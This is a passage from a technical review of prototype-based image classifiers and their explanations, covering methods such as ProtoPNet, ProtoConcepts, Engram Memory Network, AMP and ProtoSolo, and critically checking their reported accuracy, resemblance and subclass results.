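Guessing would give 17%. If the result holds, a few well-chosen pictures teach a category better than 100 unsorted ones. But each man answered only 18 scored questions, for a total of 72 answers across all four conditions, and accuracy varied widely within each condition. Jitkrittum also lists the number of participants among his questions about the paper. The 12.5-percentage-point advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance. The men were also learning to recognise foxes rather than working out why a network had labelled a picture "fox".

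### Grouping images by the evidence a network uses

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, look for several prototypes in the way a trained network reaches its decisions. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations, has three steps:

1. For each training image of a class, compute how much each unit in one layer contributed to the class score. A unit might respond to feathers, red colour or water. The contributions form a vector $\nu$.
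2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to these vectors, which means describing them as several overlapping clouds:
$$p_c(\nu)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\mu_i,\Sigma_i),\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$
Here $\mu_i$ is the centre of cloud $i$, $\Sigma_i$ describes its shape and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the class.
3. Treat each centre as a prototype, and show the training images closest to it.

A new photograph is assigned to the cloud in which its vector is most likely, and the difference $\nu-\mu_i$ shows what is unusual about it. In one example, a photograph of a flamingo matched a prototype of flamingos standing in water, but water contributed more to the score than usual and red colour contributed less.

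The method explains an existing network, which does not use the prototypes. But the prototypes summarise evidence the network uses, so they are more informative about its decisions than images chosen by appearance alone.

Adding prototypes separates images that a single prototype groups together. With one prototype, the example images for "fireboat" show boats spraying water, and with two or four they also include boats that are not spraying. The space shuttle class splits into launches, landings and museum exhibits.

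For classes with eight prototypes, Dreyer and colleagues report how many training images each one "covers", meaning how many are closest to it. These counts add up to the whole class because every image is closest to some prototype. In the car example, if a side view were the only prototype, it would cover all 100 photographs, although only 60 look like it. The count indicates how common a group is but not how well the prototype represents it.

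Dreyer and colleagues also tested the effect of adding prototypes, using 20 ImageNet classes. With more prototypes, the set became better at picking out the most important features of individual predictions, but the prototypes also varied more from one sample of training images to another.

### Real subclasses or faults in the data?

A Gaussian mixture returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the class has that many. Dreyer and colleagues set the number by hand and leave choosing it automatically to future work. Some of the groups they found in ImageNet look like natural subclasses, and others look like faults.

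| ImageNet class | Group with its own prototype | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hen | Brown, white or black hens | Natural variation in colour |
| Bald eagle | Eagles in flight or on branches | Natural variation in pose and setting |
| Tiger cat | Tigers | Wrong labels |
| Bucket | Cats in buckets | An object that often appears with the class |
| Windsor tie | Blurred pictures | Low resolution |
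| Pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) | Soldiers with their heads cut off | Cropping during training |

One of the eight prototypes for the bucket class stands out because features of cats contributed strongly to the "bucket" score. The photographs it represents are labelled correctly, since each cat is in a bucket. The prototype resembles the images near it and reflects what the network does, but it is a poor example of a bucket. Showing it can still make an explanation accurate and useful, because it reveals that the network uses cats as evidence for buckets. A single prototype of an ordinary bucket would hide this.

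Telling a subclass from a fault is partly a matter of judgment. Dreyer and colleagues list polar bears in water as an example of a model's "sub-strategies", but white wolves behind fences as a correlation that the model exploits. In both cases, the network may be using the surroundings as evidence. The mixture doesn't represent the distinction people make when they accept water as part of a polar bear's life but not fences as part of a wolf's.

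Their main test of grouping also leaves open whether the groups within a class are real. They took eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as cats or snakes, fitted one prototype to each, and checked whether new images went to the right one. Depending on the network, 56%, 67% or 71% did, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But the networks had been trained on labels that distinguish these classes. Groups within a class have no labels, so they may be much harder to recover.

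### Storing thousands of training images

If a varied class needs many prototypes, one option is to find the training images most like the new photograph instead of summarising the class. *Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) does this. It calls the stored images prototypes, but they don't have to be typical of the class, so they are instances.

The network stores 2,000 training images chosen at random. An encoder, which starts with weights trained on ImageNet, turns each stored image into a vector of 4,096 numbers and its label into a vector of 512. Let the columns of $M_x$ and $M_y$ hold these image and label vectors, and let $h$ be the vector of a new photograph. The network starts with zero for its image state $z_x$ and label state $z_y$, and gives every stored image the same weight in a list $c$. It then repeats three updates 24 times:

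$$z_x \leftarrow \sigma\big(\alpha h+(1-2\alpha)z_x+\alpha M_x c\big)$$
$$z_y \leftarrow \sigma\big((1-\alpha)z_y+\alpha M_y c\big)$$
$$c \leftarrow \text{softmax}\big(\beta_x M_x^\top z_x+\beta_y M_y^\top z_y\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, each new image state is roughly 5% new photograph, 90% previous state and 5% weighted average of the stored images. The function $\sigma$ compresses values outside the range 0 to 1. The last update gives more weight to stored images that match the current states, and softmax makes the weights sum to 1. After the last round, the network predicts a label from $z_y$ and shows the three stored images with the largest weights.

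The second update doesn't contain $h$, so the photograph can affect the label only by changing the weights of stored images. The network therefore uses stored images to reach its decision, which is one of the requirements for an explanation. But all 2,000 stored images contribute, and the viewer sees only three. One training penalty pushes most of the weight onto about three images, and another stops the network from using the same few images for every photograph.

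Kim and Ha measured resemblance with LPIPS and DISTS, two metrics that compare images using a neural network's features and roughly agree with human judgments. The table gives the LPIPS distance between a photograph and the top prototype, where a lower distance means a closer resemblance. ProtoViT and ProtoPFormer are part-prototype networks built on vision transformers, and HAM10000 is a set of skin lesion images.

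| Dataset | ProtoVAE | ProtoPNet | ProtoViT | ProtoPFormer | Engram Memory Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.233 | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.306 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.538 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.727 | 0.649 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.566 |
| HAM10000 | – | 0.519 | 0.469 | 0.540 | 0.350 |
| CUB-200-2011 | – | 0.679 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.644 |

The Engram Memory Network also had the lowest DISTS distance on all five datasets. Its lead was large for digits and skin lesions but only about 5% for birds. Three of the other four networks explain by matching parts of images, and two birds with similar beaks can look different overall, so those networks are not quite designed to find whole images that look alike.

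Kim and Ha also estimated how much the displayed images reveal about the photograph, where a score of 0 means they reveal nothing. Their network scored 0.126 on CIFAR-10, about twice the next best score. On birds it scored 0.141, only slightly above ProtoViT and ProtoPFormer, which both scored 0.138. On MNIST, ProtoVAE scored higher than their network.

The accuracy figures are less favourable than the summary in the paper, which says that the network has the highest average.

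| Dataset | ProtoVAE | ProtoPNet | ProtoViT | ProtoPFormer | Engram Memory Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 94.3% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.4% | 68.6% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 85.3% |
| HAM10000 | – | 62.9% | 80.5% | 67.0% | 88.5% |
| CUB-200-2011 | – | 22.4% | 74.1% | 50.5% | 68.7% |

Its average is 87.62%, compared with 87.54% for ProtoViT, and it comes first only on HAM10000. Some of the other methods also seem to have been trained badly. ProtoPNet's 22.4% on CUB-200-2011 is far below the 81% that Zhang, Gong and Wu got with an ordinary ResNet-50. ProtoPFormer's accuracy on HAM10000 didn't vary between runs, and its prototypes there carried no measurable information about the photographs. A network that gave every lesion the same label and the same prototype would produce those figures. Kim and Ha say they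 followed each method's official procedure, and list the lack of a unified reimplementation as a limitation.

### More stored images, same accuracy

The most useful experiment varies only the number of stored images, so weak rivals don't affect it. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Stored images | Accuracy | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96.63% | 0.575 | 0.339 |
| 500 | 96.63% | 0.559 | 0.330 |
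| 2,000 | 96.69% | 0.540 | 0.322 |
| 5,000 | 96.69% | 0.534 | 0.318 |

Accuracy hardly changed as the number of stored images per class rose from 20 to 500, but both distances fell at every step, so 500 images were better for showing something that looks like the photograph. The number of images needed for classification is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for explanation.

The reason is probably that rare kinds of photograph are often missing from a small random collection. If a kind makes up a share $q$ of its class, the chance that $r$ random images from the class include at least one is

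$$1-(1-q)^r .$$

For a kind that makes up 1% of a class, this is 18% with 20 images, 87% with 200 and over 99% with 500.

However, storing 25 times as many images lowered the LPIPS distance by only 7%, and most of that drop came within the first 2,000 images. Even with 200 images, the distance was lower than ProtoPFormer's 0.623, so the network's lead is not due only to the number of images it stores.

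Kim and Ha designed the network to reconstruct the photograph as well as label it, expecting this to favour stored images with relevant visual detail. But removing the reconstruction term from training barely changed the LPIPS distance (0.539 instead of 0.540), while removing both penalties on the weights raised it to 0.582. Controlling how many images share the weight therefore seems to matter more than reconstruction. They also didn't compare the network with a plain nearest-neighbour search using the same encoder, so it is unclear how much the 24 rounds of updates add.

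### The hidden-subclass test

A good instance should have more in common with the photograph than just its class label. Kim and Ha tested this by training networks on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, without labels for the five narrower classes in each. They then checked how often the top prototype came from the same narrow class as the photograph.

| Network | Same narrow class |
|---|---|
| Engram Memory Network | 39.87% |
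| ProtoPFormer | 19.49% |
| ProtoViT | 15.93% |
| ProtoPNet | 2.28% |

The paper gives the chance level as 1%, which is correct for an image picked at random from all 100 classes. But the networks had learned the broad categories. If a network shows an image from the right broad category with probability $a$ and picks at random within it, the image matches the narrow class with probability $a/5$. The relevant chance level is therefore close to 20% for a network that nearly always gets the category right.

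By this standard, ProtoPFormer shows no sign of matching subclasses. The Engram Memory Network does about twice as well as a random pick, which is a good result given that it had no subclass labels. But its top image came from the wrong subclass in 60% of cases, and some of its success may come from its encoder, which had already been trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes.

ProtoPNet's score of 2.28% is strangely low. A network could score 20% by showing the same picture for every photograph in a broad category, as long as the picture came from that category. If ProtoPNet did no better than guess within the right category, its score would mean that its top prototype came from that category only 11% of the time. That suggests a problem with the training or with how the test selects ProtoPNet's top prototype. Kim and Ha claim a 104.57% improvement over ProtoPFormer, but with that baseline,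 the figure mostly measures the distance from chance.

### What an instance leaves out

A well-chosen training image can match details that no class prototype could. In one of Kim and Ha's examples, the photograph shows a bird clinging vertically to a tree trunk, and all three retrieved images show the same species in the same pose.

The drawback is that an instance explains one decision and does not summarise the class. If the new photograph shows a car's interior, the three nearest instances may all be interiors, and a viewer who sees only them would not learn that 90% of the class shows cars from outside. The explanation also changes with each new photograph, which *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) gives as a reason to use typical examples as prototypes instead.

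Several prototypes are a compromise. Three car prototypes can give a fair idea of the class and include one with the right view, though the colour and background will often be wrong. Individual training images seem better for judging a single decision because they can match more of the photograph. A small set of prototypes with criticisms is better for learning what a class contains or finding faults in it.

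### Do people benefit from seeing a nearest neighbour?

Kim and Ha acknowledge that they did no study with people. Kenny, Delaney and Keane did one with 163 participants and ImageNet photographs in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023). Each participant saw 24 photographs that a network had mislabelled and 8 that it had labelled correctly. Each photograph came with a similar training image as an explanation. For half of the mislabelled photographs, boxes also marked the region that mattered most to the network and the matching region in the training image. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct.

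People mostly recognised the mistakes. With boxes, the average rating was 1.77 for one set of 12 mislabelled photographs and 1.93 for the other. Because both sets had boxes and people rated one set higher in general, the difference may come from the photographs themselves, though Kenny and colleagues treat it as evidence that highlighting affects people's judgment of certain items.

A more relevant comparison uses ambiguous photographs, such as one of a pie decorated with lemons that the network labelled "lemon". For four such photographs in one set, the average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting helps people see why an apparently wrong label is partly right. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because they chose the ambiguous photographs after seeing the ratings and the result is significant only with a one-sided test ($p=0.036$),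 which tests for a difference in only one direction.

The study also had no group that saw the photographs without an explanation. Anyone who can recognise a pie can reject the label "lemon" without help, so the low ratings for mistakes don't show that the neighbouring images were useful. Participants judged whether labels were correct. They weren't asked whether the two images looked alike or what the network would do with another photograph. A study of those questions would need to compare nearest neighbours with class prototypes, random images of the same class and no explanation.

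## Do prototypes of object parts cope with the variation?

Suppose that the head, wings and tail of a bird species can each look three different ways in photographs. If they vary independently, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and matching them all takes 27 whole-image prototypes. With separate prototypes for each part, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 are enough. Part prototypes should therefore cope much better with within-class variation, as long as a network can find the parts and recognise each look.

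Most part-prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Some of these researchers had worked on the digit network of Li and colleagues. According to the paper, that network's decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on photographs. ProtoPNet has no decoder and shows patches of training photographs instead.

### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

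For the birds of CUB-200-2011, Chen and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels. The network then works in five steps:

1. Its convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. Each prototype is a single vector of the same length. The network computes the squared distance $d$ from the prototype to each of the 49 cell vectors.
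3. It converts each distance into a similarity with the same formula as ProtoVAE, $\text{sim}(d)=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$.
4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
5. For each species, it multiplies the similarities of all prototypes by that species' weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000. A prototype initially has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.

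Here is a made-up case with two species, two prototypes each, and $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Species A, wing | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Species B, head | 1 | 0.69 |
| Species B, wing | 0.5 | 1.10 |

Species A scores 4.61 + 2.40 − 0.5 × (0.69 + 1.10) = 6.11, and species B scores 0.69 + 1.10 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 2.40) = −1.71. In a real example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype and 4.392 to a wing prototype of its species. With the same $\epsilon$, the squared distances are about 0.0014 and 0.012. A viewer can follow the sum part by part, which a single class centre doesn't allow.

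### Training in three stages

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues keep the weights fixed and train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, they minimise a weighted sum of two terms:

$$\text{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\min_{z\,\in\,x_i}\|z-p_j\|^2,\qquad \text{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z\,\in\,x_i}\|z-p_j\|^2 .$$

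Here $z$ runs over the cell vectors of photograph $x_i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of its species. The first term pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards at least one prototype of its species. The second pushes patches away from prototypes of other species.

The second stage projects each prototype onto the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct label if the prototypes move only a little and the right species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, the guarantee requires a lead of more than $2\times 10\times\log 2\approx 13.9$. Projection may also leave closer decisions unchanged, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

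The third stage adjusts only the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on a bird not looking like other species. If the negative weights reach zero in the example above, the scores become 7.00 and 1.79.

To display a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box that contains the top 5% of values. The box therefore estimates where the match came from. The network never processes the pixels inside the box on their own.

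### What the maximum absorbs

The score changes little when the object moves, because only the highest similarity among the 49 positions counts. If the bird moves 32 pixels to the left, its feature vectors move by one cell, and the maximum stays roughly the same. Background far from the bird usually doesn't affect the score, because its cells seldom have the highest similarity.

The tolerance has limits, as Chen and colleagues' results on uncropped photographs show. Three versions of ProtoPNet trained on these reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% accuracy, compared with 78.0%, 80.2% and 80.1% for the same designs on cropped photographs. Some of this loss probably comes from the background, and some from the bird taking up fewer cells.

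Taking the maximum also discards the arrangement of the parts. A head prototype and a wing prototype can each match anywhere in the image, so a bird with its head below its tail could score as well as a normal one.

A hidden part lowers the score. If a leaf covers the wing in the example, the wing prototype is matched to the closest of the other patches. If that patch is at a squared distance of 2, its similarity is 0.41. With the negative weights at zero, the total for species A then falls from 7.00 to 5.01, still well above species B. A sum over several parts can therefore give the same classification when one part is hidden, but the explanation then presents a different part of the image as the wing.

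A part that looks different from one photograph to another is a harder problem. A head in profile and a head facing the camera share few visible features, and in many species the male and female have different colours. The Clst term allows for this because each photograph needs only one nearby prototype, so some of a class's ten prototypes can represent profiles and others front views. But a prototype of a male's head in profile represents only some of the heads in its class. Parts therefore still have the problem of subclasses, though it is smaller because a head varies in fewer ways than a whole photograph.

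### Parts that can move

A prototype that covers one cell shows very little of a bird. A block of 3 × 3 cells shows more, but it matches well only if all nine pieces keep their places, and they don't when a bird lowers its head or spreads its wings. In *Deformable ProtoPNet*, Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021) let the pieces shift separately. The similarity between a prototype $p$ and a photograph with feature vectors $z$ is

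$$g=\max_{a,b}\sum_{m,n} p_{m,n}\cdot z_{a+m+\Delta_1,\;b+n+\Delta_2},$$

where $(a,b)$ is the centre of the block, $(m,n)$ identifies a piece, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are its vertical and horizontal shifts. A small part of the network predicts the shifts from the photograph. All vectors have a fixed length, chosen so that a perfect match scores 1 and each of the nine pieces contributes at most 1/9. If two pieces of the bird have moved and the cells in their old places are unrelated to them, a rigid block scores 7/9, or 0.78. If the network predicts the right shifts, the score returns to 1.

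The shifts are usually fractions of a cell, so the network has to estimate vectors between cells. Donnelly and colleagues average the squares of the entries and take the square root, which keeps the length at 1. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), this gives (0.71, 0.71). Ordinary averaging would shorten the vector to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, so a piece would lose similarity just because it fell between two cells.

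This helps with pose as long as the same pieces remain visible, but it can't recover a hidden wing or turn a profile into a front view. The predicted shifts also depend on the photograph, the location and the piece's place in the block, but not on the prototype, so at any one location in a photograph, the pieces of every prototype of every species shift in the same way.

### Several patches for one prototype

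Like a whole photograph, a single patch doesn't show which of its properties matter to the network. *This Looks Like Those*, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), presents ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches for each prototype. It turns the prototype from a point into a ball with a centre and a size $r$, and limits the similarity to

$$\min\big(\text{sim}(d),\,\text{sim}(r)\big),$$

where $d$ is the squared distance from the patch to the centre. With $r=0.1$, patches at 0.01 and 0.08 both score 2.40, and a patch at 0.5 scores 1.10. All training patches inside the ball count as equally good matches, so the network can display any of them without misrepresenting its computation. Projection is no longer necessary. Ma and colleagues remove prototypes whose balls contain no training patch.

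More patches can narrow down the explanation. In the earlier case of five properties that might matter, if the new photograph and one displayed patch share all five, the network could have relied on any of 31 combinations. If a second patch shares only colour and texture with them, and the network relied on something common to the photograph and both patches, only three combinations remain (colour, texture, or both).

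However, the training has a drawback for varied classes. ProtoPNet requires each photograph to have a patch near one prototype of its species. To get several patches into each ball, Ma and colleagues require a patch near each of the $k$ closest prototypes. When they applied the method to ProtoPNet, they set $k=10$ with ten prototypes per species, so training pulls every photograph towards all ten. This suits parts visible in every photograph but works against a prototype for front views or for females.

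### Prototypes shared among classes

Many species have a black head or a long beak, so learning a separate prototype of these parts for each species is wasteful. Ma and colleagues describe three networks that share prototypes. ProtoPShare trains an ordinary ProtoPNet and then merges similar prototypes from different classes. ProtoPool learns during training which classes use each prototype. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where the presence or absence of each part determines which branch a photograph follows.

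Sharing prototypes between classes shortens explanations, but Ma and colleagues point out that it can also make them look nonsensical, because a patch from one species may appear as evidence for another. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found this kind of problem in ProtoTree, which used only about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, with little repetition. The first prototypes on the path to a label had barely any visible connection with the class. But ProtoTree was more robust than ProtoPNet. Rotating or cropping a photograph of a western grebe didn't change its path through the tree, whereas in ProtoPNet, two of the three prototypes closest to a crop of the grebe's head came from other species.

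A shared prototype also doesn't represent a class, because it represents a feature, such as "black head", and a class is a combination of such features.

### Skis, tracks and whole snowmobiles

Birds and cars suit part prototypes unusually well because all the objects in each dataset have the same parts. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 clearly distinct ImageNet classes. It reached 97.0% accuracy there, compared with 75.9% when they trained it on CUB-200-2011.

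The explanations were less impressive than the accuracy. One prototype for the snowmobile class shows skis, but in test photographs it matched wheels, tracks and the whole vehicle. Training probably did little to make the network distinguish these. With only 30 very different classes, any feature typical of a snowmobile is enough to get the label right, and the terms in the training objective reward closeness to a prototype whether or not the patch shows the same part.

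The same thing happened with birds, so broad classes are not the only cause. A prototype for the rusty blackbird shows the neck, but the test patches closest to it showed eyes, beaks and necks. Two of the ten prototypes for the red-breasted merganser, a duck, show background from a single training photograph. Chen and colleagues remove background prototypes automatically by checking whether their nearest training patches come from many different classes. That check can miss a background that mostly occurs with one species, such as open water behind a duck.

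The researchers chose these few examples, which don't establish how often such mismatches occur. But they do show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a part prototype always matches the same part.

### Changes outside the box

A part can also seem to match when the match depends on other areas of the image. Each cell of the 7 × 7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but its feature vector depends on a much larger area because convolutional layers mix information from neighbouring positions. A box around the beak may therefore mark a vector that depends partly on the sky.

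Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph in CUB-200-2011, they took the most similar prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then altered the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each designed to lower the similarity. If the match depended only on what the box contains, the similarity would not change.

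| Network | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

On Stanford Cars, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by 28.4% and its accuracy from 88.1% to 78.1%.

This is a worst case, because the alterations are deliberate attacks. Swapping a lawn for a beach would probably do less damage. The alterations also affect everything outside the box, including the rest of the bird, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of the background. It does show that the network's match also depends on what is outside the box, contrary to the natural reading of the box.

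The differences among the networks are harder to interpret because they measure similarity in different ways. TesNet compares the directions of vectors. ProtoPNet's formula is very steep at short distances. A rise in squared distance from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers its similarity from 6.81 to 4.61, or by 32%. For two vectors of length 1, the same rise lowers the cosine of the angle between them by less than half a percent. ProtoPNet's large fall may therefore partly reflect its formula. Sacha and colleagues also suspect the similarity function, because TesNet remained robust when they removed its special training terms. The accuracy figures avoid this problem. TesNet's accuracy fell by 5.8 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet.

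Much of the dependence on outside pixels seems avoidable. Sacha and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet with random rectangles of the photographs masked, which reduced the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%. They also tried adding a penalty for differences between a photograph's similarity map and the map after masking everything outside the box. With both changes, the fall was 1.7%, and accuracy was 76.5% before the attack and 74.0% after it.

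### Why prototypes of one class become copies

The calculation with 9 part prototypes instead of 27 whole-image prototypes holds only if the nine differ from one another, and in practice they often don't. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe showed the neck, and three of the ten for the snowmobile showed skis.

ProtoPNet's score encourages duplicate prototypes. Suppose a species has a distinctive head with a similarity of 4.61 and ordinary feet with a similarity of 1.10. Five head prototypes and five feet prototypes give a total of 28.55, while ten copies of the head prototype give 46.1. If the head rarely matches other species, the copies also increase the lead over them. The Clst term doesn't penalize the copies, because it requires only one nearby prototype.

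In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the copies to neural collapse. They argue that late in training all the patch vectors of a class converge on the class centre and the prototypes follow them. This goes further than the evidence for neural collapse, which concerns one vector for each whole image. If patch vectors collapsed too, a beak and the sky behind it would receive the same vector, and ProtoPNet's prototypes for heads, wings and feet would be impossible to tell apart, which is not what Chen and colleagues found. Neural collapse may well contribute to the copying, but training rewards copying the best part even without it.

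Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes exact copies impossible. The prototypes of each class form the columns of a matrix $U_c$ that must satisfy

$$U_c^\top U_c = I,$$

so that every prototype has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Mathematicians call the set of all such matrices a Stiefel manifold. The score for a class is

$$s_c=\sum_k \sigma_{c,k}\,\max_{h,w}\big(U_{c,k}^\top F_{h,w}\big)^2,$$

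where $F_{h,w}$ is the feature vector at one position and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is the weight of the prototype. A penalty reduces unneeded weights to exactly zero. Classes start with ten prototypes, and after training, most bird photographs activate three and most car photographs four.

Prototypes at right angles to each other can still match the same part. A patch with the vector (0.71, 0.71) matches the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally, so both could point to the same head. AMP therefore also penalizes prototypes whose maps overlap in the photograph, and it has a further penalty that keeps each map concentrated in a small area.

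Jia and colleagues measure the result mostly through accuracy and four general scores for explanations. On CUB-200-2011, removing the right-angle constraint lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 85.2% and consistency from 76.8 to 65.0. Consistency reflects whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs. It is a poor test for copies, since ten prototypes that always land on the neck would be perfectly consistent. More direct evidence comes from a study in which 50 people rated, among other things, how distinct the highlighted regions were. They preferred AMP to ProtoPNet and TesNet.

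### Prototypes fixed in advance

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't learn the prototypes at all. With $m$ prototypes for each of $C$ classes, the network produces $C\times m$ maps of the photograph, and each prototype is the coordinate that corresponds to one map. For the 200 bird species and $m=5$, there are 1,000 maps. The values of all the maps must add up to 1 at every position, so raising one map's value lowers the total of the others. The network takes the highest value in each map, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and compares it with an anchor for each class, which has equal values in the class's own $m$ places and zeros elsewhere.

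The list matches the anchor more closely when more of the prototypes respond. If $k$ of the $m$ prototypes respond equally and nothing else responds, the cosine between the list and the anchor is $\sqrt{k/m}$. With five prototypes, this is 0.45 for one, 0.89 for four and 1 for all five, so a hidden part lowers the cosine only a little, while relying on a single prototype lowers it a lot.

Competition discourages copies but does not rule them out, so Carretero and colleagues go too far when they write that it prevents one place in the photograph from supporting several prototypes. Five prototypes can share a position with values of 0.2 each. If all 1,000 maps have equal values everywhere else, the list almost matches the anchor after it is scaled to length 1, with a cosine of 0.998. Carretero and colleagues do report that prototypes became more redundant when they removed competition.

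They also varied $m$ on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. Accuracy was on average 1.04 points below that of an ordinary network with one prototype per class, and 1.25 points above it with three, five or ten. A single prototype in OPAL takes its value from one position, so the experiment tests whether one part is enough to recognise a class, not whether one class centre that summarises the whole photograph is enough. Networks with one such centre do about as well as ordinary ones.

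Like the random centres of Zhang, Gong and Wu, OPAL's prototypes have no appearance before training. They are coordinates, and a viewer sees the patches that the network has learned to associate with them.

### One prototype for each decision

*ProtoSolo*, by Peng, He and Chen (2025), comes closest to explaining a photograph with a single prototype. Adding up ten similarities makes it hard to see which one mattered, so ProtoSolo keeps only the highest for each class:

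$$G_c(x)=\max_{1\le u\le 10} g_{c,u}(x).$$

Here $g_{c,u}(x)$ is the similarity between photograph $x$ and prototype $u$ of class $c$. Training pushes the weights between different classes towards zero, so the score of each class depends almost entirely on its own best-matching prototype. A viewer who asks why the network chose "American redstart" sees one prototype and the region of the photograph that matches it.

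This doesn't show that redstarts have a class prototype, because the network still stores ten for every class. One photograph may match the first and another the seventh, just as dogs on lawns and dogs on sofas could each have their own prototype. Bien and Tibshirani also classified digits by the closest of several prototypes. Each decision can be explained by a single prototype even if none of the ten represents more than a tenth of the class.

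To make up for the lost evidence, Peng and colleagues also made the network compare whole 7 × 7 maps instead of the vectors at single positions. Each map comes from one of 64 channels, and each channel responds to a particular visual pattern. They take the maximum over channels instead of positions, which removes ProtoPNet's built-in tolerance of movement. For example, if a map is zero except for a single 1, moving the bird by one cell raises the squared distance to the old map from 0 to 2 and lowers the similarity from 9.21 to 0.41. Cropping the photographs to the bird reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

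The comparison also ignores which channel a map comes from. If a map of where the network found red feathers has the same shape as a map of where it found a beak, both could match the same prototype. A high similarity might therefore mean only that two photographs have something in the same place, even if the things are different. The formula doesn't prevent this, though training may.

A real test for class prototypes would allow only one per class. Peng and colleagues write that using a single prototype degrades performance with ordinary feature vectors, because one prototype can't represent enough. They kept ten per class in their own network.

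## What do results on the standard image datasets show?

Researchers usually judge a prototype-based classifier by its accuracy on test images, but accuracy can't show that a prototype represents its class. Under the nearest-prototype rule, a photograph gets the right label as long as its own class's prototype is closer than the others, even if the photograph is far from all of them.

### Moving every prototype without changing a label

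Suppose someone adds the same vector $v$ to every prototype. If $z$ is the feature vector of a photograph and $p_c$ is the original prototype of class $c$, the new squared distances are

$$\|z-(p_c+v)\|^2=\|z-p_c\|^2+2v^\top p_c+\big(\|v\|^2-2v^\top z\big).$$

The last bracket is the same for every class. If $v$ is perpendicular to every line joining two prototypes, $v^\top p_c$ is also the same for every class. All the squared distances then change by the same amount, so no photograph's label changes, however long $v$ is.

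For example, let feature space be a plane, with the dog prototype at (0, 0), the cat prototype at (10, 0) and a photograph of a dog at (1, 0). The squared distances from the photograph are 1 to the dog prototype and 81 to the cat prototype. If both prototypes move up by 100, the squared distances become 10,001 and 10,081. The difference is still 80, so the photograph is still closer to the dog prototype, although neither prototype is now near any photograph. Real feature spaces have many more directions in which this can happen. The lines between seven prototypes span at most six dimensions, so in a space with 512 dimensions, all seven could move together in at least 506 independent directions without changing the differences between their squared distances to a photograph.

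Training normally keeps each prototype close to a training image, through terms such as $R_1$ in the digit network, and projection places it exactly on one. But a prototype can be close to one image without representing a class. ProtoPNet's Clst term does pull every photograph towards a prototype of its class, but the network can satisfy this term by changing the features, without finding a patch that looks like those in the class's other photographs.

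### Seven prototypes and 88% accuracy

While preparing a study of how people see part prototypes, Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on seven ImageNet classes: big cats, wild cats, domestic cats, foxes, wolves, collies and Swiss mountain dogs. With one prototype per class, it reached about 88% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Yet the prototypes looked very little like the image regions that the network matched to them.

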